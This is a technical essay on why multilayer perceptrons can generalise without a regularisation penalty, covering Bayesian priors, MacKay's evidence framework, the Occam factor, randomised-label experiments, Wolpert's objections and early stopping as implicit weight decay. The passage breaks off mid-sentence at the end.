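# Why multilayer perceptrons can generalise without a regularisation term, and how Bayesian theory accounts for it

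## Why good generalisation without regularisation needs explaining

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is the plainest kind of neural network. It is a stack of fully connected layers, each of which takes weighted sums of its inputs and passes them through a simple nonlinear function. With $h^{(0)} = x$ for the input, layer $\ell$ computes

$$h^{(\ell)} = \sigma\big(W^{(\ell)} h^{(\ell-1)} + b^{(\ell)}\big),$$

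where $W^{(\ell)}$ is a matrix of weights, $b^{(\ell)}$ is a vector of offsets (the biases), and $\sigma$ acts on each number separately. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers, and the numbers they compute are the hidden units. A popular choice for $\sigma$, as Fan, Ma and Zhong (2019), in *A Selective Overview of Deep Learning*, note, is the rectified linear unit or ReLU, $\max(z, 0)$. A last layer turns the final hidden units into a prediction: a number, or a probability for each of several classes. If $w$ stands for all the weights and biases together, the whole MLP is a function $f(x; w)$, and training it means choosing $w$.

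Training starts from $n$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with its correct output $y_i$. The training error $E(w)$ measures how badly a network with weights $w$ does on those examples, most simply as half the sum of squared differences between $y_i$ and the network's output $f(x_i; w)$. The test error is the same kind of measure on new examples from the same source, and the lower a network's test error, the better it generalises. Gradient descent starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the training error, using the rule $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla E(w)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a small random batch, typically 32 to 512 examples, which takes much less computation.

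A flexible network can reduce its training error by fitting noise and other pecularities of its training examples, and then do worse on new ones. This is called overfitting. The textbook remedy is explicit regularisation, a term in the training objective that penalises complex solutions. The most common such term, weight decay, is $\frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_j w_j^2$ added to the error, so a large weight lowers the total only if it improves the fit by more than its penalty. Weight size matters because large weights let the output change abruptly between neighbouring inputs.

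### The penalty as a prior

Weight decay looks like an engineering fix, but it has an exact reading in Bayesian statistics, which uses probability to describe uncertainty about the weights themselves. A prior $P(w)$ assigns a plausibility to every setting of the weights before any data arrive. The likelihood $P(D \mid w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to the training data $D$. Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior:

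$$P(w \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid w)\,P(w)}{P(D)}, \qquad P(D) = \int P(D \mid w)\,P(w)\,dw.$$

The denominator $P(D)$ is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data averaged over the prior. It is the same for every $w$, so it does not affect which weights are most probable, but it does matter when comparing two models.

Suppose now that each target is the network's output plus Gaussian noise of variance $1/\beta$, and that the prior makes every weight an independent Gaussian with mean zero and variance $1/\alpha$. Then

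$$P(w \mid D) \propto \exp\Big(-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\sum_i (y_i - f(x_i; w))^2\Big)\,\exp\Big(-\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\sum_j w_j^2\Big),$$

$$-\log P(w \mid D) = \tfrac{\beta}{2}\sum_i (y_i - f(x_i; w))^2 + \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\sum_j w_j^2 + \text{constant}.$$

In units where $\beta = 1$, the second line is squared error plus weight decay. Minimising it therefore finds the most probable weights, and the decay constant $\alpha$ encodes how small one expected the weights to be. Other penalties correspond to other priors. Williams (1994), in *Bayesian Regularisation and Pruning using a Laplace Prior*, argued for a Laplace prior instead of a Gaussian one, which penalises the absolute values of the weights rather than their squares.

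Minimising squared error without a regularisation term is maximum likelihood estimation. It finds the weights that make the training data most probable, regardless of how plausible those weights were beforehand. (Classifiers usually minimise minus the log probability of the correct labels, which is maximum likelihood by definition.) Ignoring prior plausibility may be harmless for a small network. But an overparameterised network, which has more weights than it needs to fit the data exactly, seems likely to generalise badly, because many different functions fit the data exactly. Some interpolating solutions, meaning weight settings with zero training error, pass smoothly between the training points, while others swing wildly between them.

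Radford Neal, who developed much of the Bayesian treatment of neural networks, draws the expected conclusion. A network with few hidden units is seldom a sensible model, since few real functions are a sum of three tanh curves. So one should use many units, but then, according to Neal (2022), in *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*, maximum likelihood "will lead to drastic overfitting". The Bayesian way out is to keep the large network, give it a prior, and predict by averaging over the posterior instead of trusting a single setting of the weights:

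$$P(y^* \mid x^*, D) = \int P(y^* \mid x^*, w)\,P(w \mid D)\,dw.$$

### What practitioners expected

People who trained MLPs in the 1990s had much the same expectation, partly from experience. Warren Sarle of the SAS Institute maintained the FAQ for the Usenet newsgroup on neural networks. In *comp.ai.neural-nets FAQ, Part 3 of 7*, Sarle (2002) criticised a textbook for simply asserting that neural networks can generalise, and wrote that anyone who read the newsgroup's many pleas for help knew that they "do not automatically generalize". Three conditions are typically necessary for generalisation but not sufficient, according to Sarle: the inputs must contain enough information about the target, the function to be learned must be in some sense smooth, and the training cases must be a large and representative sample.

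According to the FAQ, a network with at least 30 training cases per weight is unlikely to overfit much, and five per weight may be enough for noise-free data. Sarle saw little point in trying a network with more weights than training cases when using conventional optimisation methods, since it would probably overfit. This fits Neal's account of practice around 1990, in which people limited the number of hidden units, used weight decay, or stopped training early, sometimes on purpose and sometimes because their computers were too slow to reach the point of overfitting.

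There was already reason to doubt this picture in the 1990s. Sarle reported a finding by Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi from 1996 and 1997 that "oversize" networks trained with standard backpropagation (gradient descent that updates after each example) can reduce both training error and generalisation error. In a 1995 commentary that Mingard, Rees and colleagues quote, the statistician Leo Breiman began a list of unanswered questions with "Why don't heavily parameterized neural networks overfit the data?"

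### Two experiments that made the puzzle famous

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, asked how test error changes as a network grows. They trained MLPs with one hidden layer of ReLU units on 50,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and 40,000 colour photographs from CIFAR-10, all shrunk to 100 pixels. They used SGD with no penalty term and ran it to convergence, so a lack of computing time cannot explain the results.

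On MNIST, 32 hidden units, or 32 × (100 + 10) = 3,520 weights, were enough for zero training error. Test error kept falling as the network was made wider, and it did not rise even when the weights outnumbered the training images, which on MNIST takes about 455 hidden units. If capacity grows with the number of weights, test error should have risen beyond 32 units, because wider networks cannot fit the training set any better.

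Test error can fall as a network gets wider even when the extra width is not needed to represent the true function. Neyshabur and colleagues showed this by training a tiny network (4 hidden units for MNIST, 16 for CIFAR-10) and relabelling all the data with its predictions. A small network could then represent the true function perfectly, yet test error still fell with width on training sets of 2,000 images. They then randomised 5 per cent of the labels to give the larger networks noise to fit, and saw no significant overfitting. Weight decay, with its constant tuned on held-out data, reduced test error slightly but did not change the trend. Replacing SGD with conjugate gradient descent on the full training set gave nearly identical results, which counts against any explanation based on the randomness of small batches.

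They guessed that the optimiser steers towards solutions of low complexity, perhaps ones with small weights overall. They also asserted that the vast majority of zero-error solutions for a large network "would horribly overfit". They did not measure this, although much depends on whether it is true.

The better-known experiment is a randomisation test in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) took CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "airplane". The random labels give no information that helps classify new images. They trained the same networks with the same settings on the true labels and on the random ones. Their results for MLPs were as follows.

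| Hidden layers | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels, no weight decay | Test accuracy, true labels, weight decay | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 50.39% | 99.34% | 10.61% |
| Three of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 53.35% | 100% | 10.48% |

The networks could memorise random labels, fitting essentially the whole training set but scoring at chance on new images. SGD took only a small constant factor longer to fit these labels than the true ones. The same MLPs could also have memorised the true labels, yet when trained on them they classified about half of the new images correctly, and removing weight decay changed that accuracy by one percentage point or less. By Sarle's rule of thumb, the smaller of the two MLPs would have needed about 36 million training images.

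The unpenalised MLPs classified half the new images correctly, which is five times better than chance but not good. A small convolutional network (a design that applies the same weights at many positions in an image) reached 85.75 per cent in the same study, also without explicit regularisation. The MLPs had a training accuracy of 100 per cent, so they overfitted heavily in the ordinary sense of the word. We still need to explain why training finds a solution that gets half the new images right when solutions that get only a tenth right fit the training data equally well.

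Such solutions are easy to come by, as a short construction from the same paper demonstrates. Take an MLP with one hidden layer and a single output,

$$c(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \max(\langle a, x\rangle - b_j,\, 0).$$

We can choose $a$ so that the $n$ training inputs project to $n$ different points on a line, and place one threshold $b_j$ just before each point. The first input along the line then activates only the first hidden unit, the second only the first two, and so on. This makes the equations for the $w_j$ triangular with no zeros on the diagonal, so they have an exact solution whatever the targets are. The network uses $2n + d$ weights for inputs of dimension $d$. For CIFAR-10 as Zhang and colleagues cropped it, that is 102,352 weights, less than a tenth as many as their smaller MLP had.

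The randomisation test was aimed at theory as much as at practice. Many guarantees of generalisation rest on a measure of how flexible a class of functions $\mathcal{F}$ is. To compute one of them, the Rademacher complexity, attach a random sign $r_i = \pm 1$ to each training input, find the function in the class whose outputs agree best with those signs, and average that agreement over all draws of the signs:

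$$\mathbb{E}_{r}\left[\max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{r_1 f(x_1) + \dots + r_n f(x_n)}{n}\right].$$

For networks that fit random labels perfectly, this number is near its maximum of 1, so the resulting bound guarantees nothing. Uniform stability measures how much a training algorithm's output can change when one example changes. It does not depend on the labels, so it cannot distinguish a run that generalises from one that does not. Any explanation based only on the architecture, the optimiser and the amount of data has the same problem, so a successful explanation must involve the labels. The marginal likelihood at least meets that condition, since it is the probability of the observed labels.

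Zhang and colleagues republished the paper in 2021 as *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, adding a survey of the work it had prompted and concluding that a full mathematical account "remains challenging". *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) still found no satisfactory explanation. According to *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the detailed mechanism by which networks trained on shuffled labels come to generalise badly is also an open question.

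### What the claim is, and who disputes the cause

Sarle's warning still holds. An MLP trained without a penalty can generalise on data with enough structure, but it does not always do so. Penalties and related devices can matter a great deal in practice. When Zhang and colleagues switched off weight decay, data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) and dropout (randomly silencing units) for a large convolutional network on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, its test accuracy fell from 77.84 to 59.80 per cent, which is far above the 0.1 per cent expected by chance. They call explicit regularisation "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient". Mingard and colleagues distinguish the question of why networks generalise at all from that of how tuning gains a few more points of accuracy, and note that practitioners' experience is mostly of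 tuning.

One family of explanations attributes good generalisation to the training procedure. Gradient descent may reach only some of the solutions that fit the training data exactly. In linear models started from zero, for example, it finds the one with the smallest weights. The scale of the starting weights may affect which solution it reaches, and stopping early may act like a penalty. A preference that comes from the training procedure rather than from a term in the objective is called implicit regularisation.

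David MacKay's evidence framework of the early 1990s keeps the regularisation penalty but infers its strength from the data through the marginal likelihood, which includes an Occam factor that disfavours needless flexibility. This does not by itself explain why a network with no penalty does well. Later authors have tried to explain that in Bayesian terms, either by arguing that ordinary training behaves like approximate sampling from a posterior, or by arguing that the architecture already favours simple functions before training starts, and so provides a helpful prior even if nobody specified one.

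These views lead to different expectations on three questions that experiments can address.

1. Do networks with randomly drawn weights, kept only if they happen to fit the training set, generalise as well as trained ones? If the architecture does the work, they should. If Neyshabur and colleagues were right about the vast majority of zero-error solutions, they should do badly.
2. Does the marginal likelihood predict which networks generalise? MacKay, in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, reported a good correlation, for models well matched to the problem. The Bayesian accounts need something like it to hold more widely.
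3. Does averaging over the full posterior predict better than a single trained network? Neal's position is that overfitting should not be a problem when the model and prior are set up correctly. If careful averaging nonetheless does worse than plain SGD, then either the usual priors are poor or training supplies something that the posterior lacks.

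## MacKay's evidence framework

Weight decay requires a choice of decay constant α. If α is too large, the network is too smooth to follow the data, and if it is too small, the network fits noise. The usual method is to try several values and keep the one with the lowest error on held-out examples. In the early 1990s, David MacKay worked out how to infer α and compare networks of different sizes using the training data alone. According to his thesis, *Bayesian methods for adaptive models* (1992), over-complex and under-regularised models automatically turn out less probable, even though they fit the data better.

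MacKay's contribution was to apply an existing theory to neural networks and test it there. *Bayesian Interpolation* credits the theory to Gull and Skilling, who had used it to reconstruct images, and traces Bayesian model comparison back to the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys in 1939.

### Three levels of inference

Training minimises

$$M(w) = \alpha E_W + \beta E_D, \qquad E_W = \tfrac12 \sum_j w_j^2, \qquad E_D = \tfrac12 \sum_i (y_i - f(x_i; w))^2,$$

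which is the penalised error derived earlier, with $1/\beta$ again the noise variance. The framework applies Bayes' rule to it three times. With $\mathcal{H}$ for the model, meaning the architecture together with the form of its prior and its noise, the three steps are

$$P(w \mid D, \alpha, \beta, \mathcal{H}) = \frac{P(D \mid w, \beta, \mathcal{H})\, P(w \mid \alpha, \mathcal{H})}{P(D \mid \alpha, \beta, \mathcal{H})},$$

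$$P(\alpha, \beta \mid D, \mathcal{H}) \propto P(D \mid \alpha, \beta, \mathcal{H})\, P(\alpha, \beta \mid \mathcal{H}),$$

$$P(\mathcal{H} \mid D) \propto P(D \mid \mathcal{H})\, P(\mathcal{H}).$$

The first line gives the posterior over the weights for fixed α and β, and ordinary training with weight decay finds its maximum, $w_{MP}$. The denominator on that line is the marginal likelihood of α and β, which multiplies their prior on the second line. Averaging it over that prior gives $P(D \mid \mathcal{H})$, which multiplies the prior over models on the third line. The competing models might be a network with eight hidden units and one with twelve.

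MacKay thought that Bayesian and orthodox methods often differ little when fitting a given model to data, and that they differ mainly in how they compare models. He wrote that choosing the model with the best fit would lead "inevitably to implausible overparameterized models that generalize poorly". So he shared the common expectation that large networks generalise poorly, at least when they are chosen by fit alone.

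### The Occam factor

The marginal likelihood favours simpler models even when nobody has put in a preference for them, because for a fixed model it is a probability distribution over all possible data sets and must sum to one. A flexible model can produce many data sets and must spread its probability across them, while a rigid model concentrates its probability on a few. If the observed data are among those few, the rigid model gives them a higher probability, even if the flexible model can be adjusted to fit them slightly better.

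The size of this effect is easiest to see with one weight. Suppose the prior is uniform over a range of width $\Delta_0 w$, and that after the data arrive the posterior is a single peak of width $\Delta w$. The marginal likelihood is an integral over $w$, and its value is roughly the height of the peak times its width:

$$P(D \mid \mathcal{H}) \approx \underbrace{P(D \mid w_{MP}, \mathcal{H})}_{\text{best fit}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\Delta w}{\Delta_0 w}}_{\text{Occam factor}}.$$

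If a weight has a prior of width 10 and the data narrow its range to 0.1, its Occam factor is 0.01, which divides the model's marginal likelihood by 100. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so adding the weight increases the marginal likelihood only if it raises the log likelihood of the best fit by more than 4.6. If the data narrowed the range only from 10 to 5, the Occam factor would divide the marginal likelihood by 2, and the log likelihood would have to rise by more than 0.69.

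One can think of the first model as a hundred submodels, each covering a range of 0.1, of which only one fits the data. The more finely a weight must be tuned, the fewer of its submodels fit the data, and the more it lowers the evidence for the model. A weight that hardly matters lowers the evidence very little, because nearly all of its submodels fit.

The third line contains both the marginal likelihood and $P(\mathcal{H})$, the plausibility of the model before the data are seen. MacKay illustrates the role of this prior with E. T. Jaynes's "Sure Thing" hypothesis, which predicts exactly the data that occurred. Its marginal likelihood is enormous, but there is one such hypothesis for every possible data set, so each deserves a tiny prior probability. MacKay took the prior probabilities to be roughly equal for models that people would seriously propose, and ranked those models by marginal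 likelihood.

If one of the candidate models generated the data, its log marginal likelihood is guaranteed to be higher than that of any other fixed model, on average over the data sets it could have generated. In one of MacKay's demonstrations, the data came from a Hermite function (a polynomial times a bell curve), and the alternatives to the Hermite model included splines and a small neural network. The Hermite model had a log marginal likelihood of 42.2, compared with 27.1 for the best alternative, making it over a million times more probable. The guarantee does not hold when no candidate is true, which is the normal situation with neural networks.

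### The Gaussian approximation

An MLP has many weights, and nobody can do the integral over them exactly. The framework uses Laplace's method, which replaces the posterior near its peak by a Gaussian. Expand $M$ to second order around $w_{MP}$, where its slope is zero:

$$M(w) \approx M(w_{MP}) + \tfrac12 (w - w_{MP})^{T} A\, (w - w_{MP}), \qquad A = \nabla\nabla M = \alpha I + \beta \nabla\nabla E_D.$$

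The matrix $A$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of $M$. Its inverse is the covariance of the Gaussian, so it also provides error bars on the weights and, through them, on the network's predictions. For $k$ weights and $N$ target values, the integral is now a standard one:

$$\log P(D \mid \alpha, \beta) \approx -\alpha E_W - \beta E_D - \tfrac12 \log\det A + \tfrac{k}{2}\log\alpha + \tfrac{N}{2}\log\beta - \tfrac{N}{2}\log 2\pi,$$

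with $E_W$ and $E_D$ evaluated at $w_{MP}$. The term $-\beta E_D$ rewards a good fit. The terms $-\alpha E_W - \frac12\log\det A + \frac{k}{2}\log\alpha$ are the logarithm of the Occam factor.

This formula is exact for models that are linear in their weights. For MLPs it is an approximation, because the posterior is not Gaussian and has many peaks. Some peaks represent the same function, because swapping two hidden units, or flipping the sign of every weight into and out of a tanh unit, leaves the network's function unchanged. A network with ten tanh units therefore has $10! \times 2^{10}$, or about 3.7 billion, equivalent versions of each solution, and multiplying the estimate by that number corrects for them. Other peaks correspond to different functions. In *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, MacKay handled these by computing a separate marginal likelihood for each trained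 solution.

### How the data set the penalty

The best α and β are those at which the log marginal likelihood stops rising. Let $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_k$ be the eigenvalues of $\beta\nabla\nabla E_D$. Each describes how steeply the training error, in units of the noise, curves upward along one of $k$ independent directions in weight space. The eigenvalues of $A$ are then $\lambda_i + \alpha$. Differentiating with respect to α, treating the $\lambda_i$ as constant, and setting the result to zero gives

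$$-E_W - \frac12\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1}{\lambda_i + \alpha} + \frac{k}{2\alpha} = 0.$$

(The dependence of $w_{MP}$ on α drops out because $w_{MP}$ is a minimum of $M$.) Multiplying by $2\alpha$ and rearranging gives the first update rule, and the same steps for β give the second:

$$2\alpha E_W = \gamma, \qquad 2\beta E_D = N - \gamma, \qquad \gamma = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \alpha}.$$

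The quantity γ is the effective number of parameters. Each term in the sum corresponds to a direction in parameter space and lies between 0 and 1. It is near 1 if the data constrain that direction much more tightly than the prior does, and near 0 if the prior constrains it much more tightly than the data do.

Both rules resemble variance estimates from elementary statistics. The first sets the prior variance $1/\alpha$ to the sum of the squared weights, $2E_W$, divided by γ, as one would estimate a variance from γ samples. The second sets the noise variance to $2E_D/(N - \gamma)$. Dividing by $N$ would underestimate the noise, because the fitted weights have absorbed some of it. For the same reason, one divides by $N - 1$ when estimating the variance of a sample around its own mean. In unregularised linear regression the divisor is $N - k$, but here it is $N - \gamma$, because γ counts only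 the directions that the data have fixed.

Training with these rules minimises $M$ with the current α and β, then computes the eigenvalues and resets $\alpha = \gamma/2E_W$ and $\beta = (N-\gamma)/2E_D$, repeating both steps until α and β settle. This requires no held-out data, so every example can contribute to the fit.

### Why counting weights overstates complexity

In a linear model, the prior shrinks each weight component to a fraction λ/(λ + α) of its maximum likelihood value, where λ is the component's eigenvalue. This fraction is also the component's contribution to γ. For a model with three weights, eigenvalues of 10, 1 and 0.01, and α = 1, the fractions are about 0.91, 0.5 and 0.01, so γ is about 1.42.

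| Eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ | Contribution to γ, $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\alpha)$ | Posterior width divided by prior width, $\sqrt{\alpha/(\lambda_i+\alpha)}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.302 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.707 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.995 |

The model has three parameters, but γ is 0.909 + 0.5 + 0.010 = 1.42. Along the first direction, the fitted value is 91 per cent of the maximum-likelihood value. Along the third it is 1 per cent, so that weight stays near zero and cannot fit much noise. The last column shows how far the data narrow the prior in each direction, which is the part of the Occam factor that corresponds to the width ratio in the one-weight example. The third weight reduces the Occam factor by half a per cent. Adding a million more directions with eigenvalues of exactly zero would change neither γ nor the marginal likelihood.

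If the squared weights in this example summed to 0.71, the update rule would reset α to 1.42/0.71 = 2. If the eigenvalues stayed the same, this stronger penalty would lower γ to 1.17, and α would then be updated again.

MacKay demonstrated this with curve fitting. He fitted 37 noisy points with a weighted sum of 60 fixed bumps spaced evenly along the axis, so the model had more weights than data points. With α = 6000 the curve was too flat to follow the points, and with a tiny α it oscillated wildly between them. The marginal likelihood peaked at α = 2.5, with an error bar from 1.3 to 5.0, and this value gave a sensible curve. Making the bumps denser brought no Occam penalty, because their width limits how fast the curve can vary, however many there are.

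For polynomials, by contrast, the marginal likelihood on a smoother data set rose up to 11 coefficients and then declined, because each extra term allowed new kinds of curve. On the 37 points, the best polynomial needed 38 coefficients and still had a log marginal likelihood 28 lower than the best model made of bumps. The bump model was therefore far more plausible, even though it had more weights than data points. Its plausibility depended on the range of functions to which its prior gave appreciable probability.

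When the eigenvalues of the well-determined directions grow in proportion to the amount of data, as they do in some simple models, MacKay derived an approximate scaling law for the whole expression:

$$-\log P(D \mid \alpha, \beta) \sim \beta E_D + \tfrac12\big(\gamma \log(N/\gamma) + \gamma\big).$$

The number of weights $k$ does not appear in it. Researchers trying to predict test error without Bayesian assumptions had arrived at similar expressions. John Moody's estimate of prediction error uses the same γ, and so does a formula that Isabelle Guyon and colleagues fitted to experiments with classifiers.

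### The robot-arm experiment

The preceding arguments do not guarantee that the marginal likelihood of an actual MLP, computed with a Gaussian approximation, is related to its test error. MacKay checked this on a small artificial problem, in which a network predicts the two coordinates of a robot arm's hand from the arm's two joint angles. The training set had 200 input-target pairs, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05 on the targets. MacKay trained about 100 networks, each with one hidden layer of up to 20 units.

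The networks that fitted the training data best did not have the lowest test error, so training error alone could not identify the best network. The marginal likelihood peaked at 10 to 12 hidden units, as it should if the Occam factor works, because smaller networks fit too poorly and the better fit of larger ones does not outweigh the penalty for their extra flexibility.

At first, the marginal likelihood agreed poorly with test error, particularly for networks that had started training with large weights. MacKay concluded that the problem was the prior. A single decay constant assumes that all the weights in the network have the same typical size, and there is no reason why they should. Weights from the inputs to the hidden units depend on the units in which the inputs are measured. If input angles are converted from radians to degrees, those weights must become about 57 times smaller for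 the network to compute the same function. Weights into the output depend on the units of the output, and the biases of the hidden units depend on neither.

MacKay therefore gave these three groups separate decay constants, each inferred from the data with its own γ. In his shorter account, he described the resulting correlation between marginal likelihood and test error as "extremely good".

In *On the Use of Evidence in Neural Networks*, the physicist David Wolpert pointed out that MacKay had changed the model while looking at the test set, until the desired correlation appeared on that same set. A proper procedure would have used a separate validation set for the changes. But anyone who has a validation set and trusts it could use it to choose α directly, without needing the marginal likelihood. Wolpert also thought the curve-fitting demonstration was an easy test, since the test error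 hardly varied over three orders of magnitude in α around the chosen value.

The complaint about the test set is fair, and it makes the final correlation weaker evidence than it looks. Still, the argument from units of measurement does not depend on test data or on running the experiment at all. Some early outside support also came from *Bayesian Backprop in Action* (Thodberg, 1993), which applied the method to a spectroscopy problem and found that the networks with the highest marginal likelihood generalised well.

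MacKay regarded the initial failure as useful. If the marginal likelihood and the test error disagree, some assumption in the model may be wrong, and a researcher who looks only at test error never learns this. But MacKay also listed reasons why the two might disagree without any such flaw. Test error is noisy unless the test set is large. It also measures a single fitted function, while the marginal likelihood covers the whole posterior around it. Finally, two models may reach the same fitted function, and so have the same test error, while the one that was more flexible before seeing the data has a lower marginal likelihood. MacKay acknowledged that no theory yet connected the marginal likelihood to generalisation.

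### Is it legitimate to choose the prior afterwards?

Setting α from the data is odd, since a prior is supposed to come before the data. MacKay was at first "discontent" about this, but resolved it by taking the real prior to be a mixture over all values of α. The correct posterior then averages over these values, weighted by how probable each is given the data. If one value is much more probable than the rest, using that value alone gives nearly the same result.

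One value of α stands out only if γ is large, because the error bar on log α is about $\sqrt{2/\gamma}$. With γ = 50, the error bar is 0.2, so the data determine α to within about 20 per cent. With γ = 1.42, as in the three-weight example, it is 1.19, so α is uncertain by a factor of more than three in each direction.

Wolpert objected that the average over α needs no approximation at all, because one can do that integral by hand. With a prior that is uniform over all positive α, the result is

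$$P(w) \propto \int_0^\infty \alpha^{k/2} e^{-\alpha E_W}\, d\alpha \;\propto\; E_W^{-(k/2+1)}.$$

This expression is infinite when every weight is zero, so if the noise level is known, the exact posterior peaks at $w = 0$ whatever the data. Wolpert called that answer silly and blamed the prior on α, but it is the correct answer for that prior, and the framework's approximation gives a completely different one. MacKay's prior was in fact uniform over log α, which changes the exponent to $-k/2$ but does not remove the infinity. An upper limit on α does remove it, but if the limit is high, the peak remains close to zero.

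This is a serious objection to treating $w_{MP}$ as the most probable setting of the weights in any absolute sense, but it is less damaging to the predictions. In a space with many dimensions, the region around a distribution's highest point can contain very little of the total probability. A network with all its weights near zero fits the data so badly that, with a sensible limit on α, the region around it may contain almost none. In a footnote, MacKay himself had warned against maximising over the weights and α together. Wolpert accepted reports that the method worked well in practice, but wanted users to check the conditions under which the approximation holds, which nobody had formally done.

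Wolpert seems to be right in principle. Fixing a distribution over α also fixes the prior over weights, and the data do not change that prior. The framework allows a prior with an adjustable scale, which is still a commitment, though a much weaker one than a particular value of α.

### What follows for training without a penalty

The framework makes the success of large networks less surprising. If many directions in weight space are flat, the number of weights is a poor measure of how much a network can adapt to noise, as long as some prior constrains the weights along the flat directions. An overparameterised network must have many flat directions. At a solution with zero squared error, the curvature of $E_D$ is a sum of $N$ terms, one for each target value, and each term contributes curvature along only one direction. The smaller MLP that Zhang and colleagues trained on the 50,000 CIFAR-10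 training images had 1,209,866 weights and ten outputs. A network of that size, fitted exactly to the same images with squared error, would have at most 500,000 curved directions and at least 709,866 flat ones.

But the argument requires α to be greater than zero, and unregularised training has no α. As α shrinks towards zero in the formulas, the contribution to γ from every direction with any curvature, however slight, approaches 1. If there are $N$ such directions, γ approaches $N$ and both sides of the rule $2\beta E_D = N - \gamma$ go to zero, which leaves nothing from which to estimate the noise. The Occam factor also collapses. Once the fit has stopped improving, each tenfold widening of the prior divides the marginal likelihood by about 10 for every curved direction. Under the framework, an MLP with no penalty is therefore about as implausible as a model can be. Yet networks trained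 this way can generalise, as they did in the experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

The calculations are also least reliable for overparameterised networks. MacKay cautioned that the Gaussian approximation breaks down when data are few relative to the number of weights. In the robot-arm experiments, he believed that it failed beyond about 19 hidden units. A network with 20 hidden units has 102 weights, and the 200 training pairs contained 400 target values, so the approximation was already doubtful with about four target values per weight. In an overparameterised network, the solutions with zero error form long curved valleys instead of isolated minima. Only the prior limits the width of the fitted Gaussian along a valley floor, so the Gaussian extends in a straight line far beyond the point where the valley bends away. Neal's Monte Carlo methods avoid this problem by drawing samples from the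 posterior. The Gaussian approximation is also hard to compute for large networks, because the full Hessian of a network with 1.2 million weights has about 1.5 trillion entries.

Even a perfect calculation would leave the main question open. MacKay made clear that the posterior probability of a weight setting measures how plausible it is given the data and the assumptions, not how likely a training algorithm is to reach it. Gradient descent from ordinary starting weights may almost never reach a highly plausible solution, and an algorithm may repeatedly reach a solution with little posterior probability.

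This distinction explains how a model with a negligible marginal likelihood can still yield a good network. The marginal likelihood of the unpenalised model is an average over all the weights that an extremely wide prior allows, nearly all of them enormous. Gradient descent starts from small random weights, rather than a draw from that prior, and moves until the error is low. The function it finds could be close to the one that a sensible value of α would have selected. The framework can be used to evaluate such a function once it has been found, but does not explain why gradient descent would find it. MacKay suggested one possible reason in a short passage on early stopping, which is that gradient descent that starts near zero and stops before the minimum should end up in roughly the same place as training with weight decay.

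## Early stopping as a substitute for weight decay

To stop early, one sets aside some examples, measures the network's error on them during training, and keeps the weights from when that error was lowest. Morgan and Bourlard found this effective for neural networks in 1989, and applied mathematicians had used the same method on inverse problems since the 1970s, according to Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani's *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (2018). MacKay's remark that stopping early should have roughly the effect of weight decay is easy to check when the training error is a quadratic function of the weights. The derivation below follows Bishop's *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks* (1995).

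### The derivation for a quadratic error

With β = 1, a quadratic training error whose minimum lies at $w^*$ has the form

$$E(w) = E(w^*) + \tfrac12 \sum_i \lambda_i (w_i - w_i^*)^2,$$

where $w_i$ is the component of the weights along direction $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is the curvature eigenvalue of that direction. The slope along direction $i$ is $\lambda_i(w_i - w_i^*)$, so a gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies the remaining distance to the minimum by $1 - \eta\lambda_i$. Starting from zero, the weights after $t$ steps are

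$$w_i^{(t)} = \big[1 - (1 - \eta\lambda_i)^t\big]\, w_i^*.$$

Weight decay instead gives the shrinkage familiar from MacKay's framework:

$$w_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \alpha}\, w_i^*.$$

Both methods move the weights almost all the way to the minimum along steep directions and hardly at all along flat ones. When $\eta\lambda_i t$ is small, the first fraction is about $\eta t \lambda_i$. When $\lambda_i$ is much smaller than α, the second is about $\lambda_i/\alpha$. The two agree if

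$$\alpha \approx \frac{1}{\eta t}.$$

Training for twice as long therefore corresponds to halving the decay constant. The table shows both formulas evaluated at the eigenvalues 10, 1 and 0.01 from the earlier example, with $\eta = 0.1$.

| Steps $t$ | Matching $\alpha = 1/(\eta t)$ | Fractions covered by early stopping | Sum | Fractions covered by weight decay | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.00, 0.10, 0.001 | 1.10 | 0.50, 0.09, 0.001 | 0.59 |
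| 10 | 1 | 1.00, 0.65, 0.010 | 1.66 | 0.91, 0.50, 0.010 | 1.42 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.095 | 2.10 | 0.99, 0.91, 0.091 | 1.99 |
| 1000 | 0.01 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.632 | 2.63 | 1.00, 0.99, 0.500 | 2.49 |

For weight decay, the sum is MacKay's effective number of parameters, γ. The corresponding sum for early stopping grows during training, from 1.10 after one step towards 3. So a network with a fixed number of weights becomes more flexible the longer it trains, and stopping early limits that flexibility without removing any weights.

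The match is good in the flat direction and poor in the other two. After 10 steps, gradient descent has covered 65 per cent of the middle direction, while weight decay with α = 1 would cover 50 per cent. No single α reproduces the stopped weights, but a separate α for each direction does. Ali and colleagues proved that stopped gradient descent exactly minimises the squared error plus a quadratic penalty, whose strength along direction $i$ is

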